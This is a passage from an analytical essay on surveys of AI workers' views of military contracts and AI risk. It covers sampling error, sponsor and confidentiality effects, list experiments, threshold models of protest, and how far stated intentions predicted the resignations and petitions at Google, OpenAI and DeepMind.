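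|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: willing to work on the US battlefield contract | 8 of 19 | 42% | 23–64% |
| CSET: willing to work on the US humanitarian contract | 18 of 21 | 86% | 65–95% |
| CSET: negative about Pentagon work | 33 of 140 | 24% | 17–31% |
| Zhang: would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons | 94 of 306 | 31% | 26–36% |

The battlefield result is consistent with anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds of AI professionals being willing to build the headsets. The measured gap between the two contracts was 44 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 65. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people preferred disaster relief to the headset contract, but it gives only a rough idea of how strong that preference was.

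Estimating each contract's figure to within 5 percentage points would take about 375 respondents per contract, or nearly 1,900 for all five. At a response rate of 4 percent, CSET would have had to invite about 47,000 people, almost twelve times as many as it did.

A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences in who responds. With 1,178 responses, chance error alone puts RAND's 71 percent between about 68 and 74 percent. If people on one side of the question were twice as likely to respond as people on the other, the true figure could be anywhere from 55 to 83 percent, and that range would be just as wide with 100,000 responses. The margins of error in news reports usually cover only chance error, which is the smaller of the two for most of these surveys.

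### When the Pentagon pays

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and its Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, paid for RAND's survey. Zhang and colleagues list both the Pentagon's Minerva program and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for research on the risks of AI, among the funders of their survey, so their sponsors didn't all have the same goals.

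A survey's sponsor can affect who answers and what they say. Engineers who dislike the military may refuse to take a Pentagon survey, which would make the results more favorable to the department, or they may see it as a rare chance to complain to the people in charge. Some respondents soften their criticism out of politeness or caution, while others exaggerate it in the hope of changing the sponsor's plans.

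The sponsor may also influence the questions and the interpretation. The department wrote in its *Supporting Statement* that some employees of leading technology companies had "strong ethical objections" to building software it considered vital to national security. RAND's data protection plan for the survey, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, lists helping to "bridge the gap" between the two communities as one of the study's aims. Researchers with that aim may be quicker to conclude that the gap can be bridged.

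There is no direct evidence that any of this changed the answers. RAND doesn't appear to have varied the sponsor's name, and CSET's pilots compared two academic names, not the Pentagon's. The results are slightly reassuring because they include findings a Pentagon office would not have hoped to hear. RAND reported that most engineers were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force, and Zhang's team found very low trust in the military. Sponsorship clearly didn't eliminate criticism, but it could have reduced it by several percentage points without anyone noticing. RAND's conclusion that no "unbridgeable" divide exists deserves more suspicion than its percentages, because it depends on RAND's choice of words.

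RAND could have tested for a sponsor effect at little extra cost by naming the Pentagon at the start for a random half of respondents. The other half would have learned of its role at the end, before deciding whether to submit their answers. With 589 people in each half, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 8 percentage points. Federal rules may have made this test impossible, because the Pentagon had to show a privacy notice before the first question. An academic team with Pentagon funding would have more freedom to try it.

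### Who might see the answers

Workers may not believe a promise of confidentiality, and sometimes they have reason not to. RAND removed names from its data but acknowledged in its plan that someone could still identify a person from their job title and employment history. It also planned to give the Pentagon a copy of the data without names. The Pentagon told the officials reviewing the survey that it contained no sensitive questions, but RAND's plan warned of "some risk" to respondents if their attitudes toward the US government became known.

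That risk was greater for some respondents than for others. An engineer at a defense contractor may depend on the Pentagon for a salary and a security clearance, while an engineer at Amazon probably doesn't. If this made contractors' staff more guarded, the survey would exaggerate how much more comfortable they are with military AI than staff at companies like Amazon.

Outsiders may also ask for the data. In *DOD OMB Control No*, Mehrotra (2023) used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Pentagon for every response to the survey, and the public-records site MuckRock lists the request as awaiting a response. The data may no longer exist, because the department had promised to destroy all the information once RAND finished its report, although RAND's plan promised only to destroy files that contained contact details or linked people to their answers. Zhang's team told respondents that it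 would not share individual answers, because the field is small enough for readers to recognize people.

Answers to a few seemingly harmless questions can identify someone in a small team. Suppose a lab has 60 alignment researchers, of whom a quarter are women, a fifth are managers and a third joined in the past year. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of female managers who joined in the past year is 60 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/3, or one.

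Contracts may also make lab staff less candid in surveys. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released former employees from those terms. Nondisclosure agreements normally protect confidential information rather than opinions, but an employee may not be sure where the line is. It is safer for employees to answer a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction than one about how dangerous the model they are testing is.

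Fear may lead workers to hide different opinions at different companies. If a company tells the public that AI is dangerous, its employees may be reluctant to say they think the danger is exaggerated.

In a study published in 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed university graduates and compared their answers with official records. The graduates reported embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, more accurately online, where they had more privacy, than to a telephone interviewer. The surveys of AI workers were nearly all online, so they have this advantage. But answering online doesn't reassure someone who fears that their employer will see the data.

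### List experiments

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without anyone knowing who holds it. Researchers could use one to ask lab staff about military work. They would show a random half of the staff four harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones:

- I have worked from home this month.
- I speak more than two languages.
- I have changed teams in the past year.
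- I cycle to work.

The other half would see the same four statements plus a fifth: "I would refuse to work on a military project." If the first group averages 1.7 true statements and the second averages 2.0, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.3, so about 30 percent of staff would refuse. Someone who answers "2" hasn't revealed whether they would refuse, because any two of the statements could be true.

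In a list experiment, anyone who answers "5" reveals that all five statements are true of them, including the sensitive one, so researchers choose four harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the other four.

Its main drawback is imprecision. If 1,000 people took part and their counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the 30 percent would be about 12 points, compared with 3 points if the researchers asked all 1,000 directly. Reducing the margin from 12 points to 5 would take more than 6,000 people, probably more than Anthropic's entire staff in July 2026.

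List experiments may also be unnecessary. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of them in 2020 and found that direct questions were usually off by less than 10 percentage points. A list experiment with 1,000 lab employees would probably be too small to detect an error of that size. None of the surveys of AI workers appears to have included one. A survey of a single lab would do better to ask everyone directly and protect their answers.

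### A survey the labs could run

Outsiders can't easily sample lab staff. Pew Research Center built its list of AI experts from conference authors and presenters, and found email addresses for most of them. At a frontier lab, that method would miss nearly everyone in sales, law and recruiting, along with many engineers. Researchers could find more of them on LinkedIn, but cold emails might again get a response rate of a few percent. A credible survey therefore needs the labs' cooperation, especially their staff lists.

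Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each give a complete list of employees to the same university or survey institute, which would draw a random sample from each list. With about 370 answers per lab, most results would be within 5 percentage points of the true figure for that lab, counting only sampling error. Ryseff hoped for a similar number, 500 each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to see whether their corporate cultures produced different opinions, but the published results combine the companies.

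The response rate matters more than the number of answers. If 370 of the 460 people invited at a lab respond, the rate is 80 percent. If 24 percent of them then give a particular answer, the share among everyone invited must be between 19 and 39 percent, whatever the others think. That range is far narrower than the 1 to 97 percent for CSET's survey. An 80 percent response rate is ambitious, since even the 2020 survey of safety researchers got only 56 percent, which would widen the range to between 13 and 57 percent. Labs could help by letting staff answer during working hours. The institute could then telephone 30 randomly chosen people who didn't respond, ask them only the two most important questions, and see whether their views differ from those of the people who did.

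The institute should reuse existing survey questions where it can, so that lab staff can be compared with other groups. It could include AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and Zhang's questions about weapons, surveillance and logistics. It should also ask everyone, including those who don't object to such work, what they would do if their own employer took it on. Before sending out the questionnaire, the institute should have a few people answer it aloud and explain what they think each question means, as AI Impacts does.

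To protect staff, the institute should keep names separate from answers and never give the labs individual responses. It could withhold results for groups of fewer than 20 people, and ask about broad job categories instead of teams. Each lab should confirm in writing that taking part doesn't breach a nondisclosure agreement. The questions should ask for opinions and avoid unreleased models, so that nobody has to reveal a secret to answer.

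The survey would probably be affordable. Paying 1,110 people $100 each would cost $111,000, and the Pentagon expected to spend $650,000 on RAND's survey. The labs could share the cost, provided that none of them could change the questions after seeing the answers. They should also agree in advance that the institute will publish the results whatever they are, because a lab with a veto would be most tempted to use it if its staff turned out to be much more or much less worried than its executives say in public.

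## Whether stated attitudes predict protest and resignation

Employers and governments want to know what AI workers think mainly to predict what those workers will do. Nobody appears to have surveyed AI workers and then followed the same people to see who protested or resigned. The best available evidence is general research on intentions, together with the public record at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

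### From intention to action

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and action mostly in everyday matters such as exercise, diet and saving energy. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that tried to strengthen the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compared its later behavior with that of an untreated group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the untreated group, but changed their behavior more than only about 64 percent of that group.

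Studies that measure intentions without trying to change them also find a gap between intentions and behavior. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior across 422 studies, so intentions accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in behavior. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and then don't. If AI workers are similar, surveys of their intentions will overstate how many resign.

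According to Sheeran and Webb, people carry out intentions more often when the act is easy, when they feel morally obliged to do it, and when the intention stays stable over time. A researcher who objects to weapons may well feel obliged to resign, but resigning isn't easy. Nobody knows how stable the intention is, because Zhang and colleagues asked each researcher only once. Experience with an act tends to stabilize intentions, and few researchers have resigned in protest. People who set a goal while calm, such as when answering a questionnaire about a hypothetical project, also tend to overlook how they will feel when the time comes to act.

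### How one worker can change the size of a protest

Protests are harder to predict than individual acts because each person's decision depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else does. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers, because being one of a few strikers is riskier for them.

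Suppose 100 workers at an AI company are deciding whether to walk out over a military contract. One will walk out whatever the others do. A second will join once one colleague has left, a third once two have, and so on up to a worker who will leave only after the other 99. When the first worker walks out, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have left.

If the worker who needed to see one colleague go first has a new baby and would now rather wait for two, but nobody else changes, the first worker protests alone. She walks out as before, but nobody is willing to be second.

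A survey would show almost no difference between these two workforces. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second. If a pollster asked who would join a walkout that 50 colleagues had already joined, 51 people in each would say yes. Granovetter therefore warns that inferring what individuals want from what the group does is hazardous. A manager who saw only one person protest would probably conclude that the other 99 were content.

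The model also works for less artificial groups. If *r* is the share of people who have joined so far, then the share who will have joined at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The protest stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the formula gives a protest of about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, everyone joins, because the wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and they can set off the rest.

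Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes act a little earlier or later than their thresholds imply. A little randomness made the size of a protest more predictable, because an impulsive person could fill a gap that would have stopped it. Randomness could also start a protest in a group where nobody was willing to go first. Protests in real workplaces are therefore probably less fragile than the one in the example of the 100 workers, but a forecaster would still need to know roughly what the thresholds are, and no survey of AI workers seems to have measured them.

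### Opinions that colleagues can't see

Workers may also misjudge one another's views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the one they express in public. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they believe. When the opposition looks weak, many opponents keep quiet, which makes it look weaker still. A minor event can then lead a few to speak out, which makes it safer for others to do so.

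Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. For example, in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In *Now out of Never*, a later article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran argued that people who hid their opposition had misled others and even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

An anonymous survey is similar to Kuran's secret ballot, so it can reveal opposition that neither managers nor colleagues have noticed, but it can't show when that opposition will become public. Publishing the results could lead employees to speak out sooner if they learned that three-quarters of their colleagues agreed with them. But Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolt than before one, because it's hard to tell whether a quiet workforce is hiding any anger.

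In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military use of their models without company-set limits. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, tried to bring hidden support into the open by urging colleagues on an internal discussion channel to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted to his message with a heart, which took little effort and showed other readers that they weren't alone. Turner noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which gained about 250 signatures in a day or two.

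Visible agreement sometimes doesn't lead to action. At a conference on AI safety and ethics in Paris that week, Turner saw nearly everyone raise a hand in favor of a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business freely. The organizers had promised to poll the members before issuing one, but by his account they held no poll and issued no statement.

### The survey against Google's record

Zhang's 2019 survey asked AI researchers what they would do if their own organization took on military work they opposed. The nearest real test came a year earlier at Google, over Project Maven. By May 2018, nearly 4,000 people had signed the petition against Maven and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 85,050 employees at the end of that March (Alphabet, 2019).

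| Action | Survey: autonomous weapons | Survey: surveillance | Alphabet staff, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 4.7% |
| Resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 0.014% (known resignations only) |

If 31 percent of Alphabet's staff had resigned or threatened to, that would have been about 26,000 people. Only one employee in 7,000 is known to have resigned.

This comparison may make the survey look less predictive than it was. Most Alphabet employees were not AI researchers and may have cared less about Maven. But a dozen people would be 11 percent of Google's AI researchers only if there were about 110 of them, and Google employed many more. The survey also combined resigning with threatening to resign, and reporters may never hear about a threat made in a private meeting.

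Google also gave in within weeks of Gizmodo's report, so anyone planning to quit that summer no longer had a reason to. The dozen resignations are therefore a minimum. But the number would have to be far larger to match the survey. Even a hundred times as many resignations would have been only 1.4 percent of the workforce.

Some of the employees who left objected to more than Maven. Gizmodo's interviewees complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen, and some objected to other political decisions by the company. A survey question about a single project would not have captured those reasons.

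In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). That is five times the number who signed the Maven petition, even though walking out takes more courage than signing a petition. Harassment affected many of those who walked out personally, and it is hard for a company to punish 20,000 people.

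When Google dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, the reported reaction was much milder. *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (Langley, 2025) describes several employees posting their dismay on the company's internal message board, where staff share memes. No wave of resignations seems to have followed. Staff had little to refuse, because the new policy removed a restriction without announcing a project.

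Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the agreement on April 27, 2026. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that an open letter against the deal reached around a thousand signatures. That is about 0.5 percent of the company's workforce, roughly a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. Turner left, and so did René Mayrhofer, a director who complained that top management was making such decisions without debate, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October, and others may have left without saying so publicly.

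### Whether the survey's condition was ever met

Arguably, none of these cases tested the survey's 31 percent figure, because Zhang's respondents imagined that their organization had decided to research lethal autonomous weapons. Maven's software flagged objects in video for people to review, the 2025 decision changed a policy, and the 2026 agreement covers general-purpose models. The agreement says that Google's technology "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. The DeepMind researcher she interviewed also said that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run on a drone.

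The closest match may be the April 2018 boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a South Korean university. Fifty researchers announced the boycott because they feared that one of KAIST's centers was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. Belfield reports that KAIST soon made clear it would not work on such weapons. The case suggests that a plain accusation about autonomous weapons can produce quick, organized action. But the boycotters worked elsewhere and gave up only possible collaborations, so it is weak evidence about who would give up a salary.

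The 31 percent figure from the weapons question has never had a proper test. But the survey also asked about surveillance, which is fairly close to what Maven did, and 11 percent said they would resign or threaten to over it. That is about a third of the weapons figure, and still nearly 800 times the share of Alphabet staff known to have resigned over Maven.

If companies seldom announce that they are building autonomous weapons, a survey question that assumes such an announcement is a poor way to predict protest or resignation. A more useful question would describe a contract like Google's, which grants broad permission and includes an unenforceable reassurance, and ask respondents what they would do on the day it was signed.

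### The right order, at the wrong distances

Respondents to Zhang's survey were much more likely to say they would avoid the project or raise concerns privately than to say they would resign. This order is sensible and fits what British tech workers recalled doing at work, since far more of them had complained than had left.

However, the survey's gap between signing a petition and resigning was far too small. On surveillance, a little over twice as many researchers said they would sign a petition as said they would resign or threaten to. At Google in 2018, more than 300 people signed for each known resignation. Signing takes a minute and resigning can mean losing an income, visa or career, but both are equally easy to tick on a questionnaire.

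Avoiding the project, the most popular answer, is the hardest to check because it rarely becomes public. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, told Business Insider in April 2026 that he was a pacifist and had long ago decided that he personally would not work for militaries. Colleagues who made the same decision but didn't tell a reporter are missing from the public record.

Employees could once avoid military work by declining to join the Maven team, but avoiding it is harder now that the Pentagon can use Gemini itself. This may be why DeepMind staff who sought union recognition in May 2026 asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their wider campaign includes "research strikes," in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini. Some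 people who would once have moved to another project may now have to choose between accepting the work and leaving, and no survey has asked which they would choose.

### Why worried staff both stay and leave

Estimates of existential risk are even harder to connect to behavior. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because of the danger, while Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him and put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, was still working there. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier AI companies.

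Anthropic's lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence could lead one employee to quit and another to stay and help develop one. The July 2026 pacing statement's argument that a company can't usefully slow down alone can also justify staying. A worried researcher could similarly reason that if she resigned, someone less careful would take her job. The argument for resigning is that skilled and respected staff help a dangerous company move faster and look responsible.

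Suppose two researchers each put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. One works on safety and thinks her work lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. The other trains more capable models and thinks his work raises it by the same amount. If they care only about the risk, she should stay and he should leave. Now suppose both lower their estimates to 2 percent, and their own effects shrink in proportion. They should make the same choices as before, though with a tenth as much at stake. Whether they should stay or leave depends on whether they think their work lowers or raises the risk, and their p(doom) affects only how much the decision matters. Surveys have measured AI workers' p(doom) many times, but apparently never their beliefs about how their own work affects the risk.

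Some people may not treat their p(doom) as a guide to action. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the figure that way could say "10 percent" and go back to work without contradicting themselves. Pay, unvested shares and friends on the team can also keep a worried person in a job, whatever the argument about influence implies.

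Turner's dispute was about military work rather than extinction, but it shows how the same conviction can lead someone to stay at first and later to leave. He spent about two months trying to stop the deal from inside and sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. After Google signed, he felt he could not stay in good conscience. A survey in March would have recorded him as a strong opponent who was still employed.

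Departures can also change the results of later surveys, even if nobody changes their mind. If the most worried staff leave a lab, the average estimate of AI risk among those who remain will fall. If worried staff stay to work on safety while others leave for better-paid jobs, it will rise.

### Belfield's expectations and later events

Belfield's paper is the fullest attempt to explain when AI workers' activism succeeds. Written soon after the 2018 protests, it combines two theories. One treats AI researchers as an *epistemic community*, a network of recognized experts who share beliefs and policy aims and whom governments consult because the subject is new and technical. The other treats them as employees who bargain. Under the definition he uses, each side's bargaining power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing a deal and how well it can withstand the damage to itself.

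Belfield judged that AI workers had a good deal of this power because companies were competing for a small pool of talent. He opened the paper with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that the best thing AI researchers can do is "vote with their feet." Belfield drew on research on unions to identify five factors that affect bargaining, and considered how each might change.

| Factor | Belfield's expectation in 2020 | What had happened by mid-2026 |
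|---|---|---|
| Companies depend on consumers' goodwill | Would continue | Customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal |
| Bargaining rules favor employers | Would mostly continue | Still true, though DeepMind staff in Britain sought union recognition |
| Skilled staff are hard to replace | Would continue, perhaps weakening a little | Staff reported that automation was weakening their position |
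| Demand for talent exceeds supply | Uncertain | Layoffs and cost-cutting reduced workers' leverage |
| Workers are committed to acting together | Uncertain | A smaller share of Google staff signed than in 2018 |

OpenAI's experience supports the first expectation. After it signed its own military agreement, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted its chatbot. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. The employee was probably Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and said she left on principle, as reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Customers may have influenced OpenAI's response more than staff did, but their effects can't be separated in this case.

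Belfield was too optimistic about how hard workers are to replace. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that staff had lost much of their leverage since 2018. One who had resigned over Maven said companies want to redirect money into AI and think it may replace engineers. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. In a survey, the 100 would count ten times as much as the ten. Dean, whose departure Turner thought would hurt Google most, had left by August 2026, but no public evidence connects his decision to the Pentagon deal.

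Some of the early evidence on commitment was weak. Belfield relied partly on Doteveryone's unreliable figure for British AI workers who had left a company over harmful products. The evidence from 2026 is also ambiguous. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98 percent backed the bid for union recognition, which covered around 1,000 people. But union members were likely to support the bid, and DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted on it.

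Belfield expected AI researchers to keep their access to top decision-makers but have less opportunity to shape the debate. Turner's experience fits both predictions. He had lunch with Dean, and his proposal reached Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff, but Google signed anyway. Belfield also warned that supporters of working with militaries might be more united than opponents. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's.

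Belfield's weakest idea, which he put in an appendix, was that employees act as a *veto player*, someone whose agreement is necessary for any change. In 2018 the Pentagon and Google's management seemed unable to proceed without the engineers, but in 2026 they could. The government had meanwhile made refusing riskier by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic rejected its terms. Belfield's definition of bargaining power explains this change better than the veto idea does, because Google's staff could still harm the company, but the Pentagon could now harm it more.

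### Which questions would forecast activism

Three measures should predict activism better than general attitudes toward the military or p(doom) estimates. Research on intentions, thresholds and hidden preferences supports each one, but nobody has tested them on AI workers.

Researchers have measured only one of these attitudes well, *opposition to a specific use*. Zhang's team asked about weapons, surveillance and logistics, and RAND asked about a wider range of military scenarios. The answers date from 2019 to 2021, and none concerns a general-purpose model that the Pentagon can use for any lawful purpose.

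*Belief that colleagues agree* should matter most for petitions and strikes, but no survey of AI workers appears to have measured it. CSET asked whether people worried about what their peers would think of them for doing Pentagon work, which is a question about reputation. Researchers could ask directly, "What share of your colleagues do you think oppose this contract?" and "How many would have to sign a letter before you did?" Answers to the second question would show roughly how the number of signatures needed varies from person to person. Comparing answers to the first with the share of colleagues who say they oppose the contract would show whether workers underestimate the opposition, as Kuran's theory predicts when people hide their views.

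*Being able to leave easily* should separate those who quit from those who only sign petitions. Interviews with developers who had ethical concerns found that savings, visas and family obligations often decided whether they quit, but the large attitude surveys didn't ask about both these constraints and military work. A survey could ask how many months respondents could manage without a salary, whether their right to stay in the country depends on the job, and how many of their shares they would lose by leaving now.

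Researchers would then have to contact the same people again a year later. Resignations over ethics are too rare to be a good test on their own. If one employee in 200 left for that reason in a year, a panel of 1,000 would include about five. Transfers, private complaints and signatures are much more common, so the second questionnaire should ask about those as well.
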